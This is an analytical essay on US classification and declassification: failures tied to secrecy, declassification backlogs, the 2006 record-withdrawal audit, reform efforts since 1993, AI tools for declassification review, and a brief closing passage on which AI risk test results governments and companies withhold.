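Moynihan's real-world example was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, whose planners ignored a major opinion survey showing that Fidel Castro was popular. "Open sources simply had no standing," Moynihan wrote, as quoted by Weinstein in *The Cult of Secrecy*. This fits the experiments, but planners who wanted an invasion had another reason to ignore an unwelcome poll. Moynihan also thought public debate would have corrected the CIA's decades-long overestimates of Soviet economic and military strength. That is possible, but it can't be tested.

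### The case for keeping secrets inside

Secrecy sometimes protects good decisions. In 1944 Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, learned that the United States had been reading Japanese messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and he planned to raise it in his campaign. Clarke, who was also responsible for Venona, visited him in Tulsa and warned that doing so would reveal American codebreaking to Japan during the war. Dewey reluctantly kept quiet. Limiting Venona to a few people also made sense at first, because the Soviets had infiltrated the CIA's wartime predecessor.

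Secrecy can also make advice more honest. In the Iraq estimate, analysts admitted low confidence and recorded disagreements in the version they expected to stay secret. If they had known that Iraq would read it, they might have left out those doubts. This is a reason to keep full assessments confidential for a time, but it does not justify publishing an edited version that sounds more certain than the original.

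But narrow access can also make decisions worse. According to the 9/11 Commission, many generals and admirals lacked the clearance to read military planning papers on al Qaeda before September 2001.

### How much of each failure secrecy explains

Secrecy explains much of the public confusion over Soviet spies but only part of Truman's misjudgment. If his advisers had known that the information came from decoded cables, they would probably have taken Bentley and Chambers more seriously from 1948 onward. But Truman had been ignoring Hoover's warnings since 1945, before there were any decoded cables to share.

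The 9/11 Commission counted four lost opportunities in 2001 to find the September 11 hijackers Mihdhar and Hazmi, and secrecy explains some of them. In January the FBI missed a new link between Mihdhar and a planner of the Cole bombing, partly because it could not see the CIA's internal reports and partly because a CIA officer had not translated an interview for his FBI colleague. In the spring the CIA staff who reread the old cables did not check whether the men were in the United States. In June and August the main cause was restrictions on sharing, some of them imagined. It is uncertain whether finding the men would have stopped the attacks, and the commission also blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

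Secrecy explains very little of the mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, because people with full access to the intelligence believed it too. It explains much more of the false certainty conveyed to the public and many members of Congress before the war. The officials who wrote the public paper chose what to leave out, but they could do so undetected only because the original was classified.

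## Why is secrecy so hard to reverse?

Outsiders could compare the two Iraq texts because the White House released part of the secret one within a year. Most classified records stay secret far longer because someone has to review them before release and agencies spend little on that work. According to *Managing Secrecy*, a Congressional Research Service report (Relyea, 1998), auditors could trace about $350 million of 1992 spending directly to handling classified information, and only $6 million of that went to declassification.

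### More pages than reviewers

The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012) describes an unnamed intelligence agency that was accumulating about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of classified data every 18 months, which the board equated with 20 million four-drawer filing cabinets of text. One full-time employee can review about ten cabinets a year, so the board concluded that the agency would need two million employees to review its petabyte "each year."

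That figure is too high. At ten cabinets per reviewer a year, twenty million cabinets would take two million years of work, but the petabyte takes a year and a half to build up, so the agency would need about 1.33 million reviewers (2,000,000 / 1.5). The board made a larger error in its page counts. It put a terabyte at 112 million pages, which makes a petabyte about 112 billion, but it printed 1.2 trillion. The smaller number is more plausible because it works out to 5,600 pages per cabinet and about 225 pages per reviewer per working day. The larger one works out to 2,400 pages a day, which nobody could read line by line.

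The illustration also assumes that every file needs review, although automatic declassification covers only records of permanent historical value. If 2 percent of the petabyte qualified, the agency would need about 27,000 reviewers and would still be adding 2.2 billion pages every 18 months. The whole government declassified 1.27 billion pages between fiscal years 1995 and 2011.

In 1997 the Moynihan Commission counted more than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old that were still classified. By 2012 the National Archives had a backlog of about 400 million pages, and the board doubted that it would meet President Obama's deadline of the end of 2013 for clearing it. The backlog will be worse for electronic records. Klein notes that the Clinton presidential library holds 4 terabytes of digital information and the Obama library holds 250.

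Reviewers work slowly because they usually read every page line by line and apply their own agency's standards, though the rules never required this. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) points out that the 1995 order let old records become public without review, and that its drafters accepted that some sensitive records would be released. Agencies instead built a process meant to allow no mistakes. The board found that reviewers routinely exempted information without considering whether its release would do harm.

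### Equities, exemptions and unreadable files

Agencies with an interest in the same record usually review it one after another, with little pressure to hurry. If three agencies each take two years, the record waits six years instead of the two it would take if they worked at the same time. Agencies also rarely share their declassification guides, because they fear losing control of their information. A reviewer who doesn't know what another agency considers sensitive will refer the record to that agency to be safe.

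Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes the CIA overruling the State Department's decision to release a document. Harper blames much of the delay in declassification on the National Archives' lack of authority to declassify other agencies' records that it holds.

Some records never enter the queue because the automatic rule excludes them. It leaves out both Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. Formerly Restricted Data concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as storage sites and the size of the stockpile, and in 2012 there was no process for reviewing it systematically. For this reason, key information about the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis was still secret fifty years later, though much of it was available from sources outside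 the US government.

Delay can also make a record unusable. Classified files from 1988 came due for automatic declassification in 2013, and many files from the early decades of computing are in formats that nobody documented. An archivist who finds an old disk may not be able to tell whether it is damaged or was made for a different machine. Paper records can be out of reach too, since some agencies review them at 25 years but keep them in their own storage until they are 50 years old.

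### The nuclear files and the 1998 law

President Clinton's 1995 order led to very large releases of records, and Congress soon worried about what was in them. The Kyl-Lott amendment, part of a 1998 defense law, barred agencies from declassifying records without a page-by-page search for nuclear data. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the current text, the rule exempts collections that the government's plan lists as "highly unlikely" to contain such data. The Energy Department also had to tell Congress about nuclear data that agencies had already released by accident.

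In December 1999 the Department of Energy reported finding 25 documents containing nuclear data among about 52 million pages on the open shelves. After examining roughly 100 million more pages, it found 288 documents with 840 pages of nuclear data, or one page in about 119,000. Later batches had a higher rate. *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) describes a review of some 465,000 pages in which reviewers found 736 pages with such data, or one in about 630. By then the reviewers may have been concentrating on the boxes most likely to contain it.

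The most common inadvertent disclosures were the locations of old weapons depots, but *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that some pages concerned weapons design. *Energy Department reports on releases of nuclear information* (Government Executive, 2002) also mentions data on naval reactors, in papers dating from the early 1950s to the mid-1970s. Of the 840 pages, 80 were Restricted Data, the category that covers design, and 760 were Formerly Restricted Data.

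A bomb design from 1958 could still help a country building its first bomb, while a map of depots from the same year is of little use to an enemy. Nobody can get the design back once someone has copied it, so a careful search of files from weapons programs is easy to defend. Applying the same care to everything else is harder to justify. At about 56,000 pages per reviewer per year, reading 100 million pages line by line would take almost 1,800 years of work, or about two years for each page found. The department saved time by doing some of its checking by survey, but the board found that agencies were most determined to avoid any risk when carrying out the 1998 law.

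### Open records that went back into the vault

Other agencies began taking back records that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The historian Matthew Aid noticed that papers once available to him at the National Archives were gone. He estimated that agencies had secretly withdrawn some 9,500 documents since 1999. In early 2006, after Aid and several organizations complained and the press covered the story, Allen Weinstein, the Archivist of the United States, halted the withdrawals and ordered an audit, according to the American Historical Association.

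The auditors found that ten separate efforts had withdrawn at least 25,315 records, almost three times Aid's estimate. They judged that 64 percent of a 1,353-record sample belonged in secret files, 12 percent were questionable, and 24 percent were clearly not secret or had been reclassified without following the rules.

The 24 percent figure became the best-known result, but it describes the sample, not the withdrawn records as a whole. The auditors sampled similar numbers of records from programs of very different sizes. The Air Force had withdrawn 70 percent of all the records but supplied only 30 percent of the sample. The last row of the table below weights each program by the number of records it withdrew.

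| Who withdrew the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Proper | Questionable | Improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy presidential library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after a researcher's copies appeared online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
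| All five, as the auditors pooled them | 22,053 | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| All five, weighted by records withdrawn | 22,053 | | 71% | 17% | 12% |

By the weighted figures, about 2,600 withdrawals were improper and another 3,800 were doubtful. The other 3,262 records came from programs the auditors did not sample. The emergency agency's 100 percent is also a special case, because the agency had properly released its 134 records in 1994 and the rules in 2002 banned taking such records back. Every withdrawal was therefore improper, even if the contents were sensitive.

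The "proper" column is generous because a record counted as proper if any part of it met the standard. Among the records the CIA withdrew after the online posting, about 45 percent of the proper ones qualified only because a CIA official's name appeared on the distribution list, and in many cases someone had written the name in the margin of an unclassified paper. The Kennedy library's 98 percent is hard to reconcile with later agency rulings. Agencies ruled on 269 documents from one group that the library's staff had pulled, and 156 of them needed no protection.

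The CIA's handling of the State Department files was the worst episode. The agency had a real problem to fix, because an error had put some classified papers on the shelves. Its reviewers first proposed classifying less than 1 percent of the flagged papers in full and 68 percent in part, and releasing the rest. The agency then withheld all the flagged papers, along with a similar number of unclassified records, so that nobody could work out from the gaps which papers mattered. It had considered closing all 55 boxes instead.

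Researchers knew little of this because the National Archives had made secret agreements with the CIA and the Air Force. In *Declassification in Reverse*, published by the National Security Archive, Aid (2006) accuses the National Archives of agreeing to mislead researchers about why the records were gone. The auditors reported that all the parties now accepted that the agreements should never have been classified.

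The withdrawals were small compared with the more than a billion pages that agencies had declassified since 1995. The American Historical Association put them at some 55,000 pages. The agencies also had a fair defense, because the audit found that most of the withdrawn records did contain something that other agencies had released by mistake. After the audit, agencies had to announce withdrawals and the number of records affected, and the *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* began with the April to June 2006 quarter.

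### What became of the Moynihan Commission's proposals

The Moynihan Commission thought that urging officials to change their habits would not work and that only a law could change them. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) calls declassification "a form of deregulation." The twelve members unanimously approved 16 recommendations, including several on clearances and computer security. The table shows what became of the main ones on secrecy.

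| Proposal in 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A law setting the principles of classification | Congress never passed one, and presidents still set the rules by order |
| A ten-year limit, unless the agency certifies again that the information needs protection | Not adopted. Ten years is the default, but an official can choose up to 25 at the start |
| Release at 30 years, unless it would demonstrably harm a person or current government activity | The 25-year rule from 1995 remains, with nine grounds for exemption |
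| Weighing the public benefit of release in every decision | Officials may do this only in exceptional cases |
| A national declassification center | President Obama's 2009 order created it at the National Archives |

A House committee first recommended such a law in 1973, and Congress came closest to passing one in 1998. Four members of Congress who had served on the commission, two Democrats and two Republicans, had introduced the Government Secrecy Act in May 1997. The Senate's majority and minority leaders both signed on in March 1998, and a committee approved a rewritten version in June. The bill was waiting for a vote in the full Senate that July, but it never became law.

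Opponents could argue that the Constitution leaves military secrets to the president, but supporters could reply that Congress had already legislated on nuclear data and intelligence sources without a constitutional challenge. Relyea also found a weakness in the bill's text, which allowed classification to protect "national security" and defined that as the national defense or foreign relations. This would have written into law the vague category that had caused much of the trouble.

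The committee's version was weaker than the commission's plan in another way. Instead of ending at ten years, secrecy could continue for another 15 after a review, and beyond 25 years in "extraordinary circumstances." The bill, which did not pass, required officials to weigh the public interest against the harm, but it barred courts from reviewing classification decisions, so officials would still have judged their own secrets.

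The declassification center was created twelve years after the commission proposed it, though the board credits the center to its own 2008 report. Harper complains that the center cannot overrule the agencies, but the commission's proposal also left them in control of each decision and let them withhold their most sensitive files from the center. Creating the center therefore did not remove the main cause of delay.

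### The board's reports and the years since

The board's 2012 report contains 14 recommendations. The most prominent was to replace the three classification levels with two, because agencies already use only two levels of clearance, storage and computer network. It also proposed:

- a "safe harbor" for officials who decide in good faith not to classify something
- a "short-term" marking for information that loses its sensitivity after an event, such as a battle plan after the ceasefire, with automatic release and no review
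- an end to the three extra years that agencies get for records with several agencies' information
- a White House committee to force the changes through

Agencies responded with "a number of negative comments," and the board's chair, Nancy Soderberg, told President Obama that few officials thought there was a fundamental problem. The 2009 order still has three classification levels and has not been amended to end the three extra years.

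In May 2020 the board tried again with a report that relied mostly on technology. In the Federation of American Scientists' *PIDB Urges Modernization of Classification System*, Aftergood noted that the board had recommended much the same years earlier. This time it wanted a single official, an "executive agent," with authority to redesign the system. Aftergood thought that putting this official on a committee of agency leaders would bring back the deadlock the post was meant to break. The report did not say which agency should request the money, and he predicted that nothing would happen. He also thought the board had avoided the harder problem of deciding what should be secret when officials disagree.

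His prediction has held up fairly well. In 2023 Congress passed the Sensible Classification Act, which ordered research into using artificial intelligence (AI) for classification and declassification but did not settle what officials may classify. The Biden administration said it would revise the 2009 classification order before the end of 2024, but the order was still in force when the administration ended. A bipartisan bill from 2024, the Classification Reform for Transparency Act, would have gone further, and in September 2026 Harper was still asking Congress to build on it. She also wants each agency to spend the equivalent of 10 percent of its classification costs on declassification. In 1992, traceable spending on declassification was less than 2 percent of classification costs.

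Nobody can now measure whether efforts to reverse secrecy work. According to Harper, the last government-wide count of classification decisions covered 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original and 49 million derivative decisions.

The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) was active in 2026, and at least eight people served in its nine seats that year. It held an open meeting at the Capitol in July, according to Clark (2026), in *PIDB Executive Session held on August 26, 2026*. In September it was setting priorities for 2027, as its blog reported in *PIDB Executive Session held on September 16, 2026*. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* describes the board's main campaign, to release two sets of papers from the 9/11 Commission: a summary of the president's daily intelligence briefings, and notes of the commission's interviews with senior Clinton and Bush officials. The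 commission had wanted its records released as fully as possible, but the board was still pressing for these two sets as the 25th anniversary of the attacks approached.

A president can release records much faster when he wants to. On July 1, 2026, President Trump said he had told Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, to "declassify whatever you want" (Lim 2026, *Trump says he directed Pulte to 'declassify whatever you want'*). A former official warned that a careless release could expose hacking tools, damage relations with allies or get people killed (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). Two weeks later the administration released intelligence on China, and Trump used it to support wider claims about the 2020 election. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump stretches declassified China intelligence into broader 2020 election claims*, reported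 that the records gave new details about Chinese collection of data on American voters but did not undercut the established findings about the election. Releases like this don't shrink the backlog, and they can mislead, as the public paper on Iraq did, because an official picks the documents.

Some officials were also trying to extend secrecy in 2026. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records* describes a proposed law that would let the defense secretary deny requests made under public-access laws for "controlled unclassified information," which is sensitive material that does not qualify as classified.

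### Combest's warning

Representative Larry Combest of Texas, the Moynihan Commission's vice chairman, supported its report and sponsored the bill in the House. He agreed that officials classified too much and kept it secret too long. But he argued in his foreword, in *Protecting National Security Secrets in a "Culture of Openness"*, that if the system had to lean one way, it "should err on the side of secrecy."

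Combest was mainly concerned about releasing records in bulk, because reviewers judge one document at a time while a foreign intelligence service can read thousands together. For example, one released report might give the date of a secret meeting, another might show that American officials knew about it the next day, and a travel record might list the few people who attended. Together, the three might identify the informant, even though none of them does alone. Combest thought hasty bulk release would inevitably expose some sources and methods, and that informants would stop trusting a government that took the risk. He also objected that specialists who review old files are not available for current intelligence work. He wanted agencies to choose documents for their importance to policy or history instead of trying to release everything.

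The later evidence partly supports him. The nuclear searches and the 2006 audit show that agencies opened thousands of records by mistake during the mass releases of the 1990s. Neither measured the harm, so they can't show whether any foreign service learned something useful. His alternative also has a weakness, because officials would have to know which documents historians and relatives will want, and nobody in the Air Force would have picked the B-29 accident report.

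### Can AI clear the backlog?

Artificial intelligence is the most plausible answer to the shortage of reviewers, and several agencies are trying it. The State Department's model reviewed old cables from 1998 in record time. The Air Force briefed the board on its Automated Classification Management Environment in the autumn of 2026, according to the board's blog post *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*. Outside national security, the health department was testing AI on Freedom of Information Act requests, according to *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026).

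The earlier study of diplomatic cables gives a rough idea of what such a tool could do. Suppose an agency has a million old documents, of which 20,000 still need protection, and runs a model as accurate as the one in that study, which caught 90 percent of the secrets and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the rest. The model would flag 18,000 of the sensitive documents and 107,800 harmless ones, so people would have to read 125,800 documents, about an eighth of the total. It would miss the other 2,000 sensitive documents, and the agency would release them unread.

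Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but they would still make some, and an agency that tolerates none will have people check every page the model clears, so the tool would save very little. Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the nuclear searches showed, so a fair test would compare the model's error rate with theirs, which agencies would have to measure. A model that learns from cautious reviewers will also copy their caution. AI may also increase the amount of classified material, since Harper expects new technologies on classified networks to generate many more derivative classification decisions.

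Klein, who once chaired the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programs, updates Combest's warning. Foreign governments have their own language models, which are good at guessing missing words. A blacked-out passage leaves the surrounding sentences visible, and the size of the box shows the length of the hidden text. An adversary could train a model on leaked and stolen American documents and run it over everything the government has released. Better models could later extract more from documents that were safe when officials released them.

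Klein thinks that releasing much less would cause an intolerable loss of public trust. He suggests testing documents against such models before release. In new reports, he would replace each blacked-out passage with a short description in brackets, as Canadian oversight bodies do, which hides the length of the missing text. Readers then have to trust the description, so Klein would have the court or oversight body that wrote the report draft it, not the agency whose secrets it covers.

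## Which reforms have reduced secrecy, and why did they work?

Between October 1995 and September 1998, agencies declassified about 593 million pages of old records, more than twice as many as in the previous 16 years combined. They did so mainly because President Clinton had set a deadline in his 1995 order.

### The 25-year deadline

Before that order, an old record stayed secret until someone reviewed it. The Information Security Oversight Office's *1998 Report to the President* (1999) explains that under the 25-year rule, agencies had to spend money to keep an old record secret rather than to release it. They had until April 17, 2000, to deal with about 1.5 billion pages. The order also required them to declassify at least 15 percent of their share in the first year and similar amounts after that.

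| Fiscal year | Pages declassified (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1980 to 1994, yearly average | 12.6 |
| 1995 | 69 |
| 1996 | 196 |
| 1997 | 204 |
| 1998 | 193 |
| 2000 | 75 |
| 2001 | 100 |
| 2004 | 28 |
| 2006 | 38 |
| 2016 | 44 |
| 2017 | 46 |

The figures to 1998 come from the same report. The next three come from the office's report for 2000, its *2001 Annual Report* and its report for 2004. The last three come from the National Coalition for History, the National Archives and the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*.

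The largest releases came while the deadline was still ahead. President George W. Bush's 2003 amendment set it at the end of 2006, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2005 Declassification Report* (2005). Agencies knew that files they ignored would eventually open anyway, and the order let them release whole groups of records without reading every page. The end of the Cold War helped by making many secrets obsolete, but it can't explain the jump by itself. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the 24 million pages that agencies declassified in 1995 still far exceeded almost every earlier year, as the Information Security Oversight Office noted in its report on 1996. (The table's larger figure for 1995 probably includes records that Clinton released by a separate order.)

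Results varied widely among agencies under the same rule. The National Archives, which mostly holds other agencies' records, accounted for more than half of the 593 million pages, compared with 37.5 million for the State Department and 1.2 million for the CIA. Sixteen agencies asked the president to exempt whole series of files. After the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) examined the requests, six agencies withdrew theirs, and the other ten narrowed theirs and accepted fixed dates for later review. In March 1999 Clinton exempted about 187 million pages, or 11.5 percent of all the records due for release. The CIA kept 60 percent of its old records out of the process, while the State Department kept out less than 4 percent.

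Releases then slowed. *Openness and Secrecy* (Aftergood 2000) reports that some officials said this would have happened anyway because agencies had already opened the easy files. But Congress also required the search for stray nuclear data, then extended it to records that agencies had already declassified. The Energy Department sent 47 reviewers to the National Archives to recheck about 450 million pages. Congress provided no money for this, so the department used funds meant for new declassification. It later told Congress that it had compelling evidence of only one case in which anyone had obtained and used the misplaced secrets, involving a researcher and the location of weapons abroad in the early 1950s. This is only modest reassurance, since a foreign weapons designer would not have reported a useful find.

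By 2017 automatic declassification depended largely on agency review. Agencies reviewed 83 million pages under the program and released 55 percent of them. Many used pass-fail review, in which one sensitive passage keeps the whole document secret, and a document that fails may not be reviewed again until it is 50 years old. ISOO had found that reviewers applied their guidance fairly accurately, so it blamed the low release rate on overcautious guidance and called for "a major overhaul."

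Still, 46 million pages is more than three times the yearly average before 1995, and the program has continued under every president since Clinton. But declassification does not always give the public access. In 2006 the National Archives held 400 million declassified pages that its staff had yet to process for release.

### An appeals panel drawn from several agencies

The 1995 order also created the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which began meeting in May 1996. Requesters normally have to appeal to the agency first, but they can go straight to the panel if their original request gets no final response within a year. If the agency does not answer an appeal within 180 days, the requester has 60 days to go to the panel. The panel turned away a man who had appealed to the FBI in August 2021 and waited more than two years for an answer, because his 60 days had run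 out in the spring of 2022 (Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, 2023).

For records more than 25 years old, the panel asks whether the information fits one of the nine exceptions to automatic declassification. According to Unredacted, its members decide by majority vote, so an agency that wants to keep a record secret can be outvoted. The Federation of American Scientists points out that each reversal overrules one of the panel's own member agencies. Officials from other departments also care about national security, but they have no reason to protect that agency's reputation or territory.

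The outcomes are consistent with that explanation. By 2019, the panel had released all or part of about three quarters of the documents it had ruled on. In fiscal year 2017, people with clearances challenged 721 markings through their agencies' internal procedures. The agencies upheld 88 percent of the markings and overturned 8 percent in whole or in part. The comparison is rough because the two groups of documents differ in age and subject, but the gap is very large. The six biggest intelligence agencies reported three internal challenges in total.

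The panel's weakness is that it rules on one document at a time. It published a database of its decisions, and in March 1999 it had reviewers from 11 agencies and offices work through old cases and compare their answers with the panel's. But Unredacted found no appreciable effect on some agencies' habits.

The panel is also overwhelmed. Requesters filed a record 577 appeals in fiscal year 2017, and a handful of people accounted for much of the work. The panel ruled on 33 documents in fiscal year 2024, and more than 1,200 appeals were waiting in August 2026. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take at least 36 years, even if each appeal concerned only one document.

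### Hazel O'Leary at the Energy Department

Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's first energy secretary, announced an "Openness Initiative" on December 7, 1993. She disclosed that the government had carried out 204 secret underground nuclear tests between 1963 and 1990, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993). Thirty-six of the tests had accidentally released radioactive particles into the air. She also disclosed that the government was storing 33.5 metric tons of plutonium in six states. *New details on nuclear weapons program bared* reports that in June 1994 she disclosed the total production of weapons-grade uranium, the test of a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, and details of the human radiation experiments.

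The department had a selfish reason to do this. Its officials believed the public distrusted them so much that Congress might end some of their programs. Some officials had pressed for changes to the classification rules before O'Leary arrived, but Aftergood doubts that the initiative would have happened without her.

The most important part was a review of the classification rules, which began in March 1995. About 50 technical and policy experts from the department, its laboratories and other agencies split into seven groups and spent a year going through thousands of topics in hundreds of classification guides. They started from the principle that information should be kept secret only if officials could explain why they judged that releasing it posed an identifiable risk. The department sought public comments at every stage, and had already held public meetings around the country for 18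 months, according to the Department of Energy's *Appendix B to the Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997).

The experts recommended opening hundreds of categories, including the production history of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and protecting some others more tightly. The Department of Energy largely followed their advice, according to Aftergood (2008) in *If in Doubt, Classify*. A year later he wrote that the review had eliminated "dozens" of categories, so the number depends on how finely one divides them. The department attributed a sharp rise in declassification in 1998, the year after O'Leary left office, to the review's recommendations.

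Declassifying a category of information takes one decision, but someone still has to find the documents that belong to it. The Department of Energy held about 280 million classified pages, which would have taken nearly 9,000 person-years to review, according to the Belfer Center's *Will O'Leary Legacy Last*. Its declassification staff fell from about 130 in 1993 to 87.

The backlash to O'Leary's announcement began within days, when Frank Gaffney, a Washington Times columnist, compared it to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Opposition grew in Congress after Republicans won control in 1994, and again in 1999 after allegations that China had stolen American nuclear secrets. Representative Curt Weldon repeatedly accused the administration of leaking a warhead design to a magazine in 1995. The magazine's picture was an artist's impression based on public information from an environmental group. O'Leary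 had renamed the Office of Classification the Office of Declassification. Under pressure from Congress, Bill Richardson, a later energy secretary, removed "declassification" from its title. By early 2000 the department had almost stopped processing public requests for records that needed a classification review.

The initiative therefore depended on its sponsor, but much of the information it released could stay public without that support. Congress could slow later releases, but it could not make the 204 tests secret again.

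### Outside historians at the State Department

The State Department publishes *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history of American diplomacy. President Nixon set a 20-year target for publication in 1972, but the volumes fell further behind in the 1980s. By the end of that decade, academics, journalists and members of Congress were attacking the series for gaps in its coverage of important covert operations, according to the Office of the Historian's *A Burden for the Department?*. In October 1991 Congress passed a law requiring the series to be complete and to be published no more than 30 years after the events.

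The law also set up a committee of nine scholars. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the secretary of state appoints them but may not choose government employees, and must take six from lists that scholarly associations supply. The committee oversees the series and monitors how the department declassifies its other records. It reports every year, and since 2002 its reports have also gone to committees of Congress, according to the notes to the Code.

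This arrangement has lasted more than three decades, longer than any other reform described here. The committee can complain to Congress, but it cannot order the CIA or the Pentagon to release a document. In its report for 2025, the State Department called the slow pace of other agencies' reviews the largest obstacle to timely publication. The department released its first volume on President George H.W. Bush's foreign policy in 2025, at least 32 years after the events. The deadline and the outside committee have kept pressure on a department that was already willing to publish, but they have not overcome the resistance of unwilling agencies.

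### Pruning the classification guides

The Obama administration's 2009 order requires agencies to review their classification guides periodically. Once a guide is canceled, no one can use it to classify information, which can stop secrets from spreading into new documents. In the first review, which ended in 2012, agencies examined 3,103 guides and canceled or merged 869, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012). The Defense Department alone dropped more than 400 of its roughly 2,000 guides.

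The second review, in 2017, covered 2,865 guides and left 2,154. If the first review left about 2,200, agencies apparently added some 600 over the next five years, unless the second review covered a wider range of guides. For the third review, the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* reported a further 15 percent cut.

These figures count guides, and an agency that merges ten guides into one may keep every secret they listed. Most of the guides that disappeared in 2017 were merged into others. Agencies eliminated some categories in 2012, but the Federation of American Scientists judged in *Fundamental Classification Review Yields Uncertain Results* that the significance of the changes was unclear. Original classification decisions fell to a record low in 2016 and then rose 49 percent in 2017, the year of the second review, so they do not clearly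 follow the reviews.

The most promising example came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. It combined its classification guides into one and added notes to entries explaining why the information needs protection, what harm its release could do, and how to write about the subject without using anything secret. An official who cannot identify any harm has a reason to drop the entry. But many other guides remain poor. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides in fiscal year 2024 and found that eight broke some requirement, and that three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the user's judgment.

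### Measures that changed little

Officials have often admitted that they classify too much. Porter Goss, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that "we over-classify very badly." He later ran the CIA, but Aftergood found no reduction in classification by 2008. President Obama promised an unusually open government, but critics complained of more leak prosecutions and no fewer secrecy claims in court (Aftergood 2013).

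Training requirements have also been weakly enforced. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office checked five agencies' programs and found that only one was removing people from classified systems if they skipped required training. Another agency's course for staff who copy markings into new documents left out some of the rules on what they may not classify.

Self-inspection can help with the narrower problem of marking errors. In 2017, agencies with fewer of these errors tended to have better self-inspection programs and software that helps apply the right markings. But checking documents against a guide, as the auditors did, cannot show that the guide itself is wrong. Agencies also do not always act on what outside inspectors find. When ISOO made return visits, agencies had dealt with only 39 percent of its earlier findings.

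Reducing the number of people with original classification authority may also have little effect, because some of them never use it. At one agency, four officials had held the authority for nearly 15 years without making a classification or declassification decision.

### Aftergood's explanation

Aftergood divides secrecy into three kinds. Genuine national security secrecy prevents harm, bureaucratic secrecy comes from hoarding and rivalry between offices, and political secrecy hides embarrassment. Officials defend all three as national security. He argues that people outside the originating office can best tell them apart, since they have less to gain from bureaucratic or political secrecy. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Government Secrecy* (2009), he applies this to Obama's rule that officials should not classify in cases of significant doubt. The rule would be useless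 if only the classifier's doubts counted, but it could change a great deal if inspectors, auditors and judges could act on theirs.

This partly conflicts with his 2008 argument that agencies should lead the reviews of their own rules, because outside pressure usually provokes resistance inside. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different tasks. Deciding whether a category of weapons data is still dangerous takes experts, most of whom work for the agency, but an official from outside the agency can judge a disputed document. The Energy Department's review combined both approaches by including experts from other agencies and inviting the public to comment. ISOO's account of the 2017 guide reviews lists specialists, users of the guides and senior officials, but not the public, and those reviews achieved less.

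The comparison is suggestive but not a fair test, because the Energy Department in 1995 had decades of Cold War secrets to discard, and agencies in 2017 had no such easy targets. Aftergood also drew his lessons from a few successes and did not similarly study panels and reviews that failed. He accepted that no procedure can stop officials who are determined to abuse the rules.

His account gives too little weight to deadlines. The panel had ruled on 3,168 documents by 2019, while the approaching deadline had led agencies to declassify 593 million pages in three years. The panel's documents are probably more valuable per page, because someone wanted each of them, but no panel could have reviewed the rest. The deadline lost much of its effect once agencies could use their own cautious guidance to decide what to withhold. Releasing documents by default works best when someone other than the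 agency decides on the exceptions, as ISOO's review of the file exemptions in the late 1990s showed.

| Reform | Working part | Result | Did it outlast its sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic declassification (1995) | A default of release, with a deadline | 593 million pages in three years, up from about 12.6 million a year | Yes, but agencies released only 55 percent of the pages they reviewed in 2017 |
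| Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (1995) | Decision-makers outside the originating agency | Full or partial release of about three quarters of the documents decided by 2019 | Yes, but with more than 1,200 appeals waiting in 2026 |
| Energy Department openness drive (1993) | A committed leader, helped by outside experts and public comment | Disclosure of 204 secret tests and the end of dozens of secret categories | The program faded after 1997, but the released facts stayed public |
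| State Department historical committee (1991) | Outside monitors and a legal deadline | Regular public scrutiny, but volumes still miss the 30-year goal | Yes, because Congress put it in law |
| Reviews of classification guides (2009) | A recurring legal deadline | 869 of 3,103 guides canceled or merged in 2012, with an unclear effect on the number of secrets | Yes, with further reviews in 2017 and 2022 |

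## Which AI risk findings are being withheld, by whom and on what grounds?

In 2026 the American government stopped publishing its test results on individual AI models and refused to release its rules for reviewing new ones. AI companies publish more than the government, but they choose what to test and what to report. Neither side has listed everything it is holding back, so most known cases came to light through leaks, a lawsuit and the companies' own admissions.

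### Four things a tester can withhold

Suppose a laboratory tests whether an AI model can break into computers. It builds a practice network of 20 machines, each with a hidden flaw, and decides in advance that a model needs extra safeguards if it breaks into ten or more. The model breaks into 14. The laboratory could withhold the result, the ten-machine threshold, the machines and their flaws, or the fact that it ran the test.

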